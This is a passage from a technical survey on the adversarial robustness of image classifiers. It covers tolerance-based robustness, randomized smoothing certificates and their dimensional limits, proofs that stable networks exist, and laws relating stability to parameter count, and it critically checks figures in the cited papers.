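4. If the label changes halfway between x and x′, the distance from x to the change is half of this.

For κ = 0.01 and n = 3,072, (0.02)^(1/3,072) is about 0.9987, and the radius is 0.0013ε. If ε is 8 of a pixel's 256 levels, the radius is about one hundredth of a level, so no other stored image lies within it. A radius of one level would require a κ of about 3.5 × 10^(−179).

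Even this radius needs stronger assumptions than the corollary states. The fourth step assumes that the nearest change of label is at the midpoint, which does not follow from the other steps. Zhang and Sun's more general Theorem 3.4 uses only the fact that the label a fills at most half of the cube around any point with another label. This gives a radius of 2ε(1 − (½ + κ)^(1/n)), or 0.00044ε here. The two formulas agree only when n = 1.

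The theorem also requires a classifier that gives every point the most common label in the cube around it. Zhang and Sun state that every optimal classifier does this, but the classifier that is wrong on the rational numbers is a counterexample. It is optimal by their measure if the data have a density and stay farther than ε from zero, yet its label changes arbitrarily close to every input. Their proof shows only that, if the neighbours' labels are held fixed, giving a point the most common of those labels is never worse than giving it another.

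Trained networks generally do not meet this condition either. Zhang and Sun replaced the labels of 12 networks with a vote over 100 noisy copies of each input, and the scores rose by 0.1 to 5.3 percentage points. The scores would not have changed if the networks had already agreed with the vote on every input. Passing a noise test is therefore not enough to justify applying the corollary to a network.

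If the boundary is flat, the true radius is much larger than the formula gives. For example, an error share of 1% puts the boundary at least 0.024ε away, about 19 times as far as the corollary guarantees. But this result depends on the boundary being flat, and the corollary was meant to avoid assumptions about the boundary's shape.

Because the guaranteed radius is so small, the limit on accuracy with a tolerance is close to the limit without any robustness requirement. Zhang and Sun estimate that a CVaR network scores within 0.2 points of the limit on CIFAR-10 with κ = 0.1 and ε = 2/255. This implies a limit of about 91%, which is too low, because the noise-trained network in PRBench scores 92.1% on the same criterion with a radius nearly four times as large.

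### Are rare failures acceptable?

Zhang and Sun defend the tolerance by comparing it to aviation, where safety certification keeps the probability of a violation below a nonzero threshold. Robey and colleagues cite similar practices in control theory and operations research. The comparison is fair when no adversary chooses the perturbations, as with sensor noise, and the noise used in testing resembles the noise in use. One can then multiply the failure rate by the number of uses and decide whether the expected number of errors is tolerable. At a failure rate of 1%, a system that labels 10,000 images a day would make about 100 errors a day from noise, so a 1% tolerance is often too high even for random noise.

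ρ does not apply to an attacker's perturbations because they don't come from the distribution that defines it. An attacker who can compute gradients searches directly for perturbations that the network misclassifies. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the accuracy of Robey and colleagues' network from 93.77% under noise to 0.71%.

Even an attacker who knows nothing about the network can exploit a tolerance of 1% by repeatedly adding fresh noise to the input. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1%, the first success takes 100 attempts on average, and the chance of at least one success in 459 attempts is 99%. Lowering ρ to one in a billion would stop this attacker in practice. It would not stop an attacker who can use gradients, because a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions could still be as close as about 0.11ε to the input.

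## Randomized smoothing: from noise to a worst-case guarantee

Randomized smoothing turns a low failure rate under noise into a worst-case guarantee by changing the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and define a new one, g, by a vote over noisy copies of the input:

g(x) = the label c with the highest P(f(x+s) = c),

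where s is Gaussian noise of size σ in each component. If f labels 80% of the noisy copies of a photograph "cat" and no more than 10% anything else, g labels the photograph "cat". An attacker who alters the photograph shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount, and a small shift can change the shares only a little.

### How fast the vote can change

Let a be the label that g gives x. Let p_A be the share of noisy copies of x that get the label a, and p_B the share that get the runner-up label. The attacker adds a perturbation v to x.

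1. The noisy copies of x follow a bell curve centred on x, and those of x + v follow the same curve centred on x + v. The ratio of the second density to the first at a point z depends only on how far z lies in the direction of v, and it grows with that distance.
2. We know nothing about f except the two shares, so we look for the f that loses the most votes for a. It gives the label a to the points where the ratio is lowest and other labels to the rest (the Neyman–Pearson lemma, from the theory of statistical tests). By step 1, its boundary is a plane at right angles to v.
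3. This plane lies σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Moving the centre towards it by |v| leaves the label a with a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |v|/σ). Every other f with the same p_A leaves it at least as much.
4. By the same reasoning, the share of any other label rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + |v|/σ).
5. The label a stays ahead as long as the share in step 3 exceeds the share in step 4, which means that |v| is below

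R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

This is the certified radius. For the cat photograph with σ = 0.5, it is 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.28), or 0.53. With two labels, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Ford and colleagues used the short formula to estimate the distance from an image to f's nearest error, an estimate that works only if f's boundary is nearly flat. The same formula gives a guarantee for g that holds for any f. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can improve this guarantee without knowing more about f, because for any perturbation longer than R, some f with the same two shares makes g change its label.

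### When 100,000 samples all agree

For a neural network, the certification procedure has to estimate p_A by sampling. It draws 100 noisy copies to pick a candidate label, then 100,000 fresh ones to count how often f gives that label. It uses the count to compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence, and sets p_B to 1 minus that bound. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns the label and the radius. Otherwise it abstains.

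The best possible outcome is that all N samples agree. If the true share were p, this would happen with probability p^N, which falls to 0.001 at p = 0.001^(1/N). For N = 100,000 that is 0.99993, and

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(0.99993) ≈ 3.8σ.

With this many samples, the procedure can't return a radius above 3.8σ for any input. It returns 3.8σ even when f gives every input the same label and g's true radius is infinite. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 samples that all get the same label, 5σ takes 24 million, and 6σ takes 7 billion.

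The guarantee covers every perturbation shorter than R, including one chosen by an attacker who knows f and σ. The remaining 0.1% is the risk that the procedure drew an unrepresentative sample.

### The guarantee is about g

The classifier that is wrong on every rational number shows how different f and g can be. Gaussian noise lands on a rational number with probability zero, so these errors don't affect the vote, and g is the ordinary threshold classifier. At x = √2, the certified radius computed from the exact p_A is √2. This radius is correct for g but not for f, which has adversarial examples arbitrarily close to √2.

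The two can also disagree at the clean input. Cohen and colleagues give an example on the line with σ = 1. With one choice of its parameter, f outputs −1 between −0.613 and 0.613 and 1 everywhere else. At x = 0, 54% of the noisy copies fall outside the interval, so g outputs 1 there, and the certified radius is 0.1. Within that radius f outputs −1 at every point. (The certificate is also far too cautious, since g outputs 1 on the whole line.)

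Anyone who wants the protection therefore has to deploy g, which means running f many times on each input. Predicting a label takes fewer samples than certifying one. With 100 samples and σ = 0.25, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds in 2019. The prediction procedure abstains when the vote is close, which happened for 12% of images with 100 samples and 1% with 10,000. Even inside the certified radius, an attacker can move the input to where the vote is nearly tied, which forces g to abstain but doesn't make it wrong.

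A certificate for g also covers f when f is linear with two labels, because g and f are then the same classifier, and R is exactly the margin. For other classifiers, a noise-stable label of f guarantees a radius only for g. If an image has a persistence of σ* at the 70% level, the measure used in *Persistent Classification*, then smoothing with σ = σ* gives g a radius of at least 0.52σ*.

### Certified accuracy

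The certificate applies to whatever label g gives the input, right or wrong. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that g labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. If g behaved like the classifier with 93 stable labels out of 100, 8 of which are wrong, a perfect certification procedure would issue 93 certificates, but the certified accuracy would be 85%.

Cohen and colleagues report these figures for ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 network as f:

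| Radius | Certified accuracy | Noise σ | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 0.25 | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 0.50 | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 0.50 | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 1.00 | 44% |

If they used their usual 100,000 samples, the third row must contain an error, because the largest possible radius at σ = 0.5 would be 1.91. The 19% probably comes from σ = 1, where accuracy on clean images is 44%.

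A perturbation of length 1 can change one pixel value over its whole range, or a thousand values by 8 of their 256 levels each. These were the first useful certificates of their size for ImageNet, but they came with a large loss of clean accuracy. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder for f to recognise.

### The same argument with noise from a ball

Almost-sure epsilon-stability concerns uniform noise from a ball, so we ask what smoothing with that noise would guarantee. Suppose f gives the label a to almost every point of the ball of radius δ around x, which is the best result any test with this noise could produce. Let h be the classifier that gives each point the label f assigns most often under uniform noise from the ball of radius δ around that point.

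1. The vote at x + v is over the ball centred on x + v. Where this ball overlaps the first one, almost every point has the label a. Outside the overlap we know nothing, so we assume that every point has some other label.
2. The label a is certain to win if the overlap fills more than half of the ball.
3. The overlap is made of two equal caps, each cut off by a plane at distance |v|/2 from a ball's centre. It fills half the ball when each cap fills a quarter.
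4. In n dimensions, the component of the noise in any one direction is nearly normal with size δ/√n. A quarter of a bell curve lies beyond 0.674 standard deviations, so |v|/2 = 0.674δ/√n and the certified radius is

|v| ≈ 1.35δ/√n.

This is 0.024δ for n = 3,072 and 0.0035δ for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 pixel values. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, derive an exact formula for any share of agreement, which gives the same value when agreement is complete. In one dimension their formula gives δ, because two intervals of length 2δ overlap by half when their centres are δ apart.

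A better proof would not give a larger radius, because if f outputs another label everywhere outside the ball, h changes its label just beyond 0.024δ. In that case f itself keeps its label up to distance δ, so smoothing has made the label about 41 times less robust. This happens because nearly all of a ball's volume in high dimensions lies next to its surface, so a tiny shift moves half of it outside.

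Gaussian noise has no such edge. If it has the same typical length, then σ = δ/√n, and the ball's limit of 1.35δ/√n is 1.35σ. Gaussian noise reaches 3.8σ after 100,000 unanimous samples. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Yang and colleagues, uniform noise from a ball and other round distributions did about as well as Gaussian noise against Euclidean attacks, but not better.

The shape of the noise matters more for other norms. With uniform noise from a cube of half-width λ, shifting the cube by t along one axis removes a share t/(2λ) of its overlap with the original, whatever the dimension. If all noisy samples get the same label, the certified radius is λ against attacks measured by the sum of absolute changes. Against attacks that may change every pixel value, the same noise certifies only 2λ(1 − (3/2 − ρ)^(1/n)), where ρ is the share of noisy samples that get the same label. With ρ = 1 −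 κ, this is the formula in Zhang and Sun's general theorem. They derived it for an optimal classifier that already agrees with its own vote. Smoothing doesn't need that assumption because it uses the vote as the classifier.

### Does certification need exponentially many samples?

Sutton and colleagues argue that their exponential bound for flat boundaries counts against algorithms that use random noise to certify or defend classifiers. If random noise almost never changes a label, they write, such algorithms need exponentially many samples, and therefore exponentially large computations, to find even one sample that changes it. They name three examples: the method of Cohen and colleagues, an earlier 2019 certificate by Li and colleagues, and UniT, a 2023 method by Ye and colleagues for text classifiers.

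Finding a flaw in f by chance does take that many samples when the noise is only a few times as long as the attack, but none of the three methods searches for such flaws. A certificate for g doesn't depend on finding a changed label, and it is largest when no label changes.

Their Theorem 1 concerns a flat boundary at distance ε. In that case g equals f, so we can compare the certified radius with the true one. The table shows what we would typically achieve with 100,000 samples of Gaussian noise.

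| Noise | Dimensions | Chance that a draw changes the label | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = ε | 3,072 | 16% | 0.985ε |
| σ = ε | 150,528 | 16% | 0.985ε |
| typical length 10ε | 3,072 | 1.5 × 10^(−8) | 0.69ε |
| typical length 10ε | 150,528 | about 10^(−329) | 0.10ε |

With σ = ε, the procedure recovers nearly the whole distance, and the number of samples doesn't depend on the dimension. Even in the third row, where none of the samples is likely to change the label, their agreement certifies more than two thirds of the distance. The claim of exponential growth is right for the last row, because the number of samples needed to certify a fixed share of ε grows exponentially with the dimension if the total length of the noise stays at 10ε. But the noise doesn't have to be that short. Cohen and colleagues used the same 100,000 samples per image on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, which took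 15 and 110 seconds per image, respectively.

For noise drawn from a ball, more samples would hardly help. A thousand unanimous draws already certify 98% of 1.35δ/√n, the limit for infinitely many draws.

High dimension does make classification harder for f. With σ = 0.25, the noise added to an ImageNet photograph has a length of about 97, nearly 200 times the radius of 0.5 in the first row of Cohen and colleagues' results. A network trained only on clean photographs will often misclassify such noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained f with noise. Sutton and colleagues found that this kind of training lowers accuracy and does little to protect f from attack. Both findings are compatible with smoothing, because its purpose is to protect g, even with some loss of accuracy.

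### Limits in high dimension

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a 2021 general upper bound on the Euclidean radius.

The bound is 5/√n times a radius that contains nearly all of the noise. For a ball, this gives 5δ/√n, about 3.7 times the exact limit. For Gaussian noise, whose length grows as σ√n, the dimension cancels and leaves about 5σ. The "curse" therefore limits the radius only relative to the length of the noise. It does not rule out certifying a fixed Euclidean radius in any dimension, provided that f tolerates noise with a fixed σ.

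Attacks that may change every pixel value slightly are harder to rule out. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a large class of noise distributions, the largest certifiable change per pixel value shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of pixel values. On ImageNet, a Euclidean radius of 0.5 guarantees protection when all 150,528 values change by up to a third of one level. On CIFAR-10, the same radius allows 2.3 levels, well below the 8 usually tested.

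Yang and colleagues extend the limit to every smoothing method that uses only the probabilities of f's labels under noise, even if the noise differs from input to input. Their proof assumes that any two inputs at distance 1 or more remain distinguishable after the noise is added. They call this assumption very mild, but when distance is the largest change in any pixel value, such inputs can include two photographs that differ in a single pixel, which a classifier doesn't need to tell apart.

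Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging 4-by-4 blocks of pixels reduces the standard deviation of independent noise to a quarter, so an image with four times the width and height can take four times the σ and keep its coarse features. The Euclidean radius then grows fourfold, while the certified change per pixel value stays the same. The theorem does not apply here because single pixels are no longer distinguishable. Larger images help only when the extra pixels repeat information that f could already use.

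Yang and colleagues suggest collecting more information about f than its label probabilities, though one such method was 100 times slower. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) instead adds the noise in a lower-dimensional space, after removing features that vary little in the data but are vulnerable to attack.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Because the theorem assumes nothing about f, a better f gives better certificates without any new proof. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) describes Gaussian smoothing as the "gold standard" among certified defences and says the strongest performers are methods based on diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove noise. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes the procedure, which adds Gaussian noise to the image, cleans it with the diffusion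 model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The diffusion model and classifier together serve as f, so the classifier no longer has to recognise noisy images.

Denoised images still differ from natural ones, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that making the classifier robust to this difference significantly improves the certificates. In ImageNet tests with a classifier that labels 88.6% of clean images correctly, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that extra denoising steps add randomness and lower clean accuracy. Taking five votes instead of one raised certified accuracy at radius zero but lowered clean accuracy further.

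Some of the clearest recent results are for attacks whose size is measured by the sum of absolute changes. The table compares the best CIFAR-10 results of Yang and colleagues with those in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), which ran its certification on two small, cheap computers.

| Radius (sum of absolute changes) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
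| Yang and colleagues, 2020 | 74% | 63% | 48% | 40% |
| Laplace-bridged, Jetson Orin Nano, 2026 | 83.8% | 80.1% | 77.0% | 75.7% |
| Laplace-bridged, Raspberry Pi 4, 2026 | 85.0% | 82.7% | 79.3% | 77.0% |

Certified accuracy at radius 3 has nearly doubled, although the gain may reflect both a better f and a better way of certifying. The choice of computer should not affect certified accuracy, so the one-to-three-point gap between the last two rows must come from other differences in the set-up.

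Computing time remains the main practical obstacle. At 110 seconds per image, the standard method takes over 1,500 hours on one graphics processor to certify all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, according to *RRISE* (2026). *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote, so a new image needs no large sample. A single calibration step on held-out data then turns the predictions into radii that are valid with high probability. This type of calibration, called conformal prediction, usually gives a guarantee on average over inputs that resemble the calibration data. Cohen and colleagues' sampling procedure is slower, but its 99.9% confidence applies to each image separately, even an unusual one.

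## Whether networks with stable labels exist, and how large they must be

Randomized smoothing stabilizes a vote over many noisy copies of an input, but leaves open whether a network's own labels can be both accurate and stable. In *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?*, Liu and Hansen (2025) prove that a network can be nearly as stable as the function it is meant to learn. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono et al., 2026) shows that a network needs many parameters to fit noisy training labels and remain stable.

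### Why a Lipschitz constant cannot measure this

The usual measure of a function's sensitivity is its Lipschitz constant, the smallest L such that |f(x) − f(z)| ≤ L·|x − z| for every pair of inputs. A small L limits how much any perturbation can change the output. But a classifier's output jumps from one label to another. The threshold classifier outputs 0 at −0.001 and 1 at 0, so L is at least 1,000, and closer pairs raise this bound without limit. The same happens to any classifier that uses two labels on a connected space. L is therefore infinite both for a single threshold and for the classifier that is wrong on every rational number.

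Leaving out the inputs near the threshold makes L finite but arbitrary. If all inputs lie between −1 and −0.1 or between 0.1 and 1, L is 1/0.2, or 5. Liu and Hansen point out that L grows as more data narrow the gap. They also note that labeling the classes 0 and 1,000 instead of 0 and 1 multiplies L by 1,000 without changing the task. L is also arbitrary when computed for a network's class scores, which are continuous. Von Berg and colleagues note that multiplying every score by ten makes L ten times as large but changes no label.

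### Two distances to the nearest other label

Liu and Hansen measure stability by distances between inputs. Their h(x) is the margin:

h(x) = inf { |x − z| : f(z) ≠ f(x) }.

A second distance, τ(x), is the largest radius at which almost every point of the ball around x has the label f(x), so exceptions of measure zero don't count. It is never smaller than h(x). The label at x is almost-surely epsilon-stable exactly when ε ≤ τ(x). It is worst-case epsilon-stable whenever ε < h(x), and at ε = h(x) worst-case stability depends on a tie.

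For the threshold classifier on the interval from −1 to 1, the distances h and τ both equal |x|. If we change the label of the single point 0.5 from 1 to 0, h at x = 0.4 falls from 0.4 to 0.1, because an attacker can move the input to 0.5, but τ stays at 0.4. At 0.5, both distances are zero, since almost every neighbour has the other label.

Class stability is the integral of the distance over the whole domain, written S for h and T for τ. Dividing by the domain's volume gives the average distance.

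| Classifier on the interval from −1 to 1 | h(0.4) | τ(0.4) | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with the label changed at 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6875 | 1 |
| The same, with labels changed at 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.375 | 1 |
| Wrong on every rational number | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, τ is zero at 0.4 because 0.4 is rational; at irrational inputs, τ is |x|. Liu and Hansen print 0.5 for S in the third row, but the integral is 0.375. Their examples also omit the part of their definition that gives every point outside the domain an extra label, which makes the edges count as a boundary. With the edges included, S is 0.5 for the plain threshold.

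Neither measure depends on the correct label. Moving the threshold from 0 to −0.5 raises S from 1 to 1.25, whichever threshold is correct. If the edges count, a constant classifier is the most stable one on this interval.

### A network can be about as stable as the function it copies

The theorem about h applies to any non-constant f with finitely many labels, any closed and bounded region, and any ε > 0. It guarantees that some network gives the label f(x) at every input in the region where f is defined and h(x) > ε. One hidden layer is enough if its width is unlimited. If depth is unlimited instead, a width equal to the number of input dimensions plus the number of labels plus 2 is enough, which is 3,084 for CIFAR-10. The activation function must be continuous and not a polynomial, and the deep version also requires it to have a continuous, nonzero derivative at some point. ReLU meets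 all of these conditions.

The proof is short:

1. For each label i, define an ideal score that equals h(x) where f(x) = i and zero elsewhere.
2. These scores are continuous, because h shrinks to zero as x approaches the boundary. Their Lipschitz constant is at most 1.
3. By the universal approximation theorem, some network has scores within ε/2 of the ideal ones throughout the region.
4. Where h(x) > ε, the network's score for f(x) is above ε/2 and all its other scores are below ε/2.

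The network is also stable at such an input. Every point at a distance less than h(x) − ε from x has the label f(x) and is more than ε from any other label, so the network labels it f(x) too. As long as the region contains these points, the network's margin is at most ε smaller than f's.

For the classifier that is wrong on every rational number, h is zero everywhere and the theorem promises nothing. The theorem about τ covers such cases. It requires f to be measurable and its domain to be closed and bounded. For any positive tolerances ε₁ and ε₂, and any finite list of inputs with τ(x) > 0, there is a network with one hidden layer that

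- has a measure-based class stability T of at least T(f) − ε₁,
- disagrees with f only on a set of volume below ε₂, and
- gives the label f(x) at every input on the list.

The condition τ(x) > 0 excludes points such as the altered 0.5 from the list. The paper's abstract gives this result for S, but the theorem and proof are about T.

The network constructed in the proof is more stable than the theorem guarantees. When τ(x) is large, it gives the same label to every point in a ball around x of radius almost τ(x). It is therefore worst-case stable there, even if the function it approximates is only almost-surely stable. This agrees with the earlier finding that a network with continuous scores can have measure-zero exceptions only at ties.

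Neither theorem requires f to label inputs correctly. If f is the correct labelling, the network is nearly as accurate and as stable as the task allows. The theorems also apply to a flawed classifier, in which case the network copies f's errors and makes them about as stable as they were in f. Liu and Hansen take f to be the ground truth, but admit that the existence of a ground truth is debatable.

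### Why existence does not provide a method

Writing down the ideal scores requires knowing how far every input is from the true boundary, and with that knowledge there would be little need for a network. A training set gives the value of f at only finitely many points. The theorems also give no upper bound on the number of units.

Ordinary training also pushes the score of the correct label towards 1 and the others towards 0, right up to the boundary, whereas the ideal scores fade to zero there. To switch from (1, 0) to (0, 1) across a strip of width 2ε, the scores need a Lipschitz constant that grows as 1/ε, although the labels and class stability can be the same as with the ideal scores. Liu and Hansen write that training therefore does not usually converge to the ideal scores.

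Even if a stable network exists, there may be no algorithm for computing it. The paper cites problems for which a good network provably exists but no algorithm can compute one beyond a certain accuracy, and it leaves finding that limit for stable classifiers to future work. If the domain is unbounded, different inputs may need different networks, and it is not known whether a computer could always choose the right one.

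Computing a finished network's class stability exactly is NP-hard, according to von Berg and colleagues, so both groups estimate it by attacking the network.

### Fitting noise smoothly takes about nd parameters

From here on, n is the number of training examples and d the number of input dimensions. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that if a function with numerical outputs and p parameters fits noisy data more closely than the noise level, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order √(nd/p). About n parameters are usually enough to fit n examples, but a smooth fit takes about nd. That many are also enough, because a function that stores every example and places a smooth bump on each needs only n(d + 1) numbers.

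Von Berg and colleagues replace the Lipschitz constant by class stability. They define it as S(f) = E[h(x)], the expected margin of an input from the data distribution, instead of integrating over the domain. Their main theorem is for two labels and makes three assumptions:

- **Isoperimetry.** For some constant C, every bounded function g with Lipschitz constant L satisfies P(|g(x) − E[g]| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−dt²/(2CL²)). A slowly changing function is thus nearly constant on the data. Bell-curve data with a typical length of 1 satisfy this with C = 1.
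- **A finite set of candidate classifiers.** The natural logarithm of their number is p, which must be at least n. For a network stored with 32 bits per weight, p is at most about 22 times the number of weights.
- **No gaps or awkward ties.** The input space is path-connected, and the region with the label 1 includes its own boundary.

The theorem limits the Rademacher complexity of the candidates, which measures how well the best of them can match n coin-flip labels. If every candidate has class stability above S, the complexity is at most

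K · max { 1/√n, (√C/S)·√(p/(nd)), 2·exp(−dS²/(8C)) },

where K is an unspecified constant. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Replace the jump at a classifier's boundary with a ramp that reaches S/2 to either side. The ramp has Lipschitz constant 2/S.
2. The margin h has Lipschitz constant 1. By isoperimetry, it is below S/2 with probability at most 2·exp(−dS²/(8C)), and everywhere else the ramp and the classifier agree.
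3. The ramp is nearly constant on the data, so it can hardly match random labels. The chance that it does so on n examples falls like exp(−a·ndS²/C) for some constant a.
4. There are e^p candidates, so the chance that at least one succeeds is at most e^p times as large. It stays negligible unless p is at least of order ndS²/C.

The law of robustness for classifiers follows. Let R* be the lowest error rate that any candidate achieves on new data, and suppose that R* is at least η and that n is large enough. With high probability, every candidate whose training error is at most R* − η then has

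S(f) < max { (3K/η)·√(Cp/(nd)), √((8C/d)·log(6K/η)) }.

For a fixed S, p must therefore grow in proportion to nd, which is about 47 million for MNIST and 154 million for CIFAR-10. In slides for a talk, von Berg and colleagues raise the concern that their argument gives only n√d, or 2.8 million for CIFAR-10. The published paper adds the third assumption to get nd.

"Large enough" is a real restriction. At 95% confidence, η = 0.01 requires about 295,000 examples, nearly six times the CIFAR-10 training set.

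The correct labels appear in this law only through the two error rates, because S(f) compares f with itself and the complexity bound does not involve the data's labels. The law also requires noise. If a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly, a linear classifier with d + 1 parameters can fit every example, and the law does not apply. Bubeck and Sellke add that one could avoid their conclusion by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level.

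If the weights can take any real value, the set of networks is infinite, and a tiny change in the weights can reverse every label. For example, if the score is w·tanh(x), every label reverses when w changes sign. Von Berg and colleagues handle this case with a stricter measure, the average of |g(x)|/L, where g is the score and L is its Lipschitz constant. Moving x by a distance r changes g by at most L·r, so this ratio is never larger than the margin. Multiplying all the scores by ten also leaves it unchanged. The law for infinite sets has the same form, with an extra logarithmic factor.

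### A stable fit can be useless on new inputs

Suppose the inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 in many dimensions, and a classifier outputs 1 everywhere except within 0.5 of a training example labelled −1, where it outputs −1. Random points on such a sphere are almost always more than 1 apart, so the classifier fits every training label, however noisy. A new input is typically about 1 away from the nearest region labelled −1, which makes S about 1. Storing the classifier takes n(d + 1) numbers, in line with the law. But it labels practically every new input 1, so if the classes are equally common, it is wrong about half the time.

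This is a general consequence of isoperimetry. Nearly every input lies within a few multiples of 1/√d of any region that holds half the data, so a classifier that uses both labels equally often has margins of that size, no matter how many parameters it has. For Gaussian data of typical length 1, the highest possible S for such a classifier is 0.8/√d, or 0.014 for d = 3,072, which a flat boundary through the centre achieves. An S of 3/√d is possible only if at most about 0.13% of inputs get the rarer label.

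Von Berg and colleagues calculate that their bound improves on a standard one once S exceeds √(C/d), and call this a mild requirement in high dimensions. No evenly balanced classifier meets it on these data. The law is more informative for data in several well-separated clusters, each of which satisfies isoperimetry on its own. Von Berg and colleagues write that their framework extends to such mixtures, where a classifier can use both labels and still have large margins.

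Without isoperimetry, the lower bounds on Lipschitz constants are much weaker. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, prove a bound of order √(n/p) for networks fitted to any bounded data. It lacks the factor d that appears under isoperimetry, so it gives no reason to use far more than n parameters. They also prove a bound of order n^(1/d) for any function fitted to the data, and for CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004.

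None of these laws directly limits errors on perturbed new inputs. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) makes one connection to such errors, using squared error against the fixed true value. If the average training loss is r, an attacker with radius ρ can raise it to at most (√r + Lρ)². On new data, the loss is at least the noise variance, with or without an attack. With r = 0, L = 1, ρ = 0.1 and a noise variance of 0.04, the loss under attack is at most 0.01 on the training set and at least 0.04 on new data. A smooth function that has memorized noise therefore looks more robust on the training set than it is on new data.

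### What happens when networks get wider

Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 units. They also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and MNIST networks whose units output only 0 or 1. Each network had to label at least 99% of its training images correctly. The narrowest eight-layer network did not reach that level on CIFAR-10 within 400 passes through the data. The researchers repeated every run with five random seeds.

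To estimate the margin of a test image, they ran several attacks, limiting the perturbation's length to values from 0.01 to 2, and recorded the length of the shortest perturbation that changed the network's label. If every attack failed, they recorded 2. The attacks succeeded on more than 90% of images.

On CIFAR-10, the average margin rose with width and then levelled off. Test accuracy followed the same pattern, but weight norms, an older way of predicting accuracy, did not. The eight-layer networks had about 1.2 million weights at a width of 256 and 36 million at 2,048, so all of them were below nd. Over that range, the law's upper bound on S rises by a factor of about 5. Because K is unknown, it is unclear how close the networks came to this bound. The law also does not imply that a larger network will be more stable.

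On MNIST, the eight-layer networks at first became less stable as they got wider. The narrow networks had needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99% accuracy, while the widest had needed only two. Longer training increases margins, and when all the networks trained for seven passes, stability rose with width throughout. Extending the range to 16,384 units, or about 1.9 billion weights, also restored the upward trend among the wide networks. The length of training can matter as much as the number of parameters.

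Another test used artificial bell-curve data with 784 dimensions. When the data were concentrated, stability rose with network width and then levelled off, but when the data were more spread out, the widest networks were less stable than narrower ones.

A recorded margin may be too large, because a successful attack can miss a shorter one, or too small, because a recorded 2 can stand for a larger margin. Von Berg and colleagues discuss only the second problem and call their values conservative. A more serious limitation is that the fully connected networks labelled only about 50% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The attacks looked for a change in the network's own label, so about half of the images in the average were already mislabelled before the attack. Counting those images as having a margin of zero would show whether the wider networks also resisted attack better.

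Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with a 2018 experiment in which another group trained MNIST networks to resist attacks. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. The law gives an estimate of 1 to 10 million parameters if one replaces the 784 pixels with an "effective dimension" of 15 to 150. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, 10 to 1,000 times as many as the robustly trained networks of 2021 had. Bubeck and Sellke describe these estimates as highly speculative, since nobody knows the right dimension or noise level for photographs.
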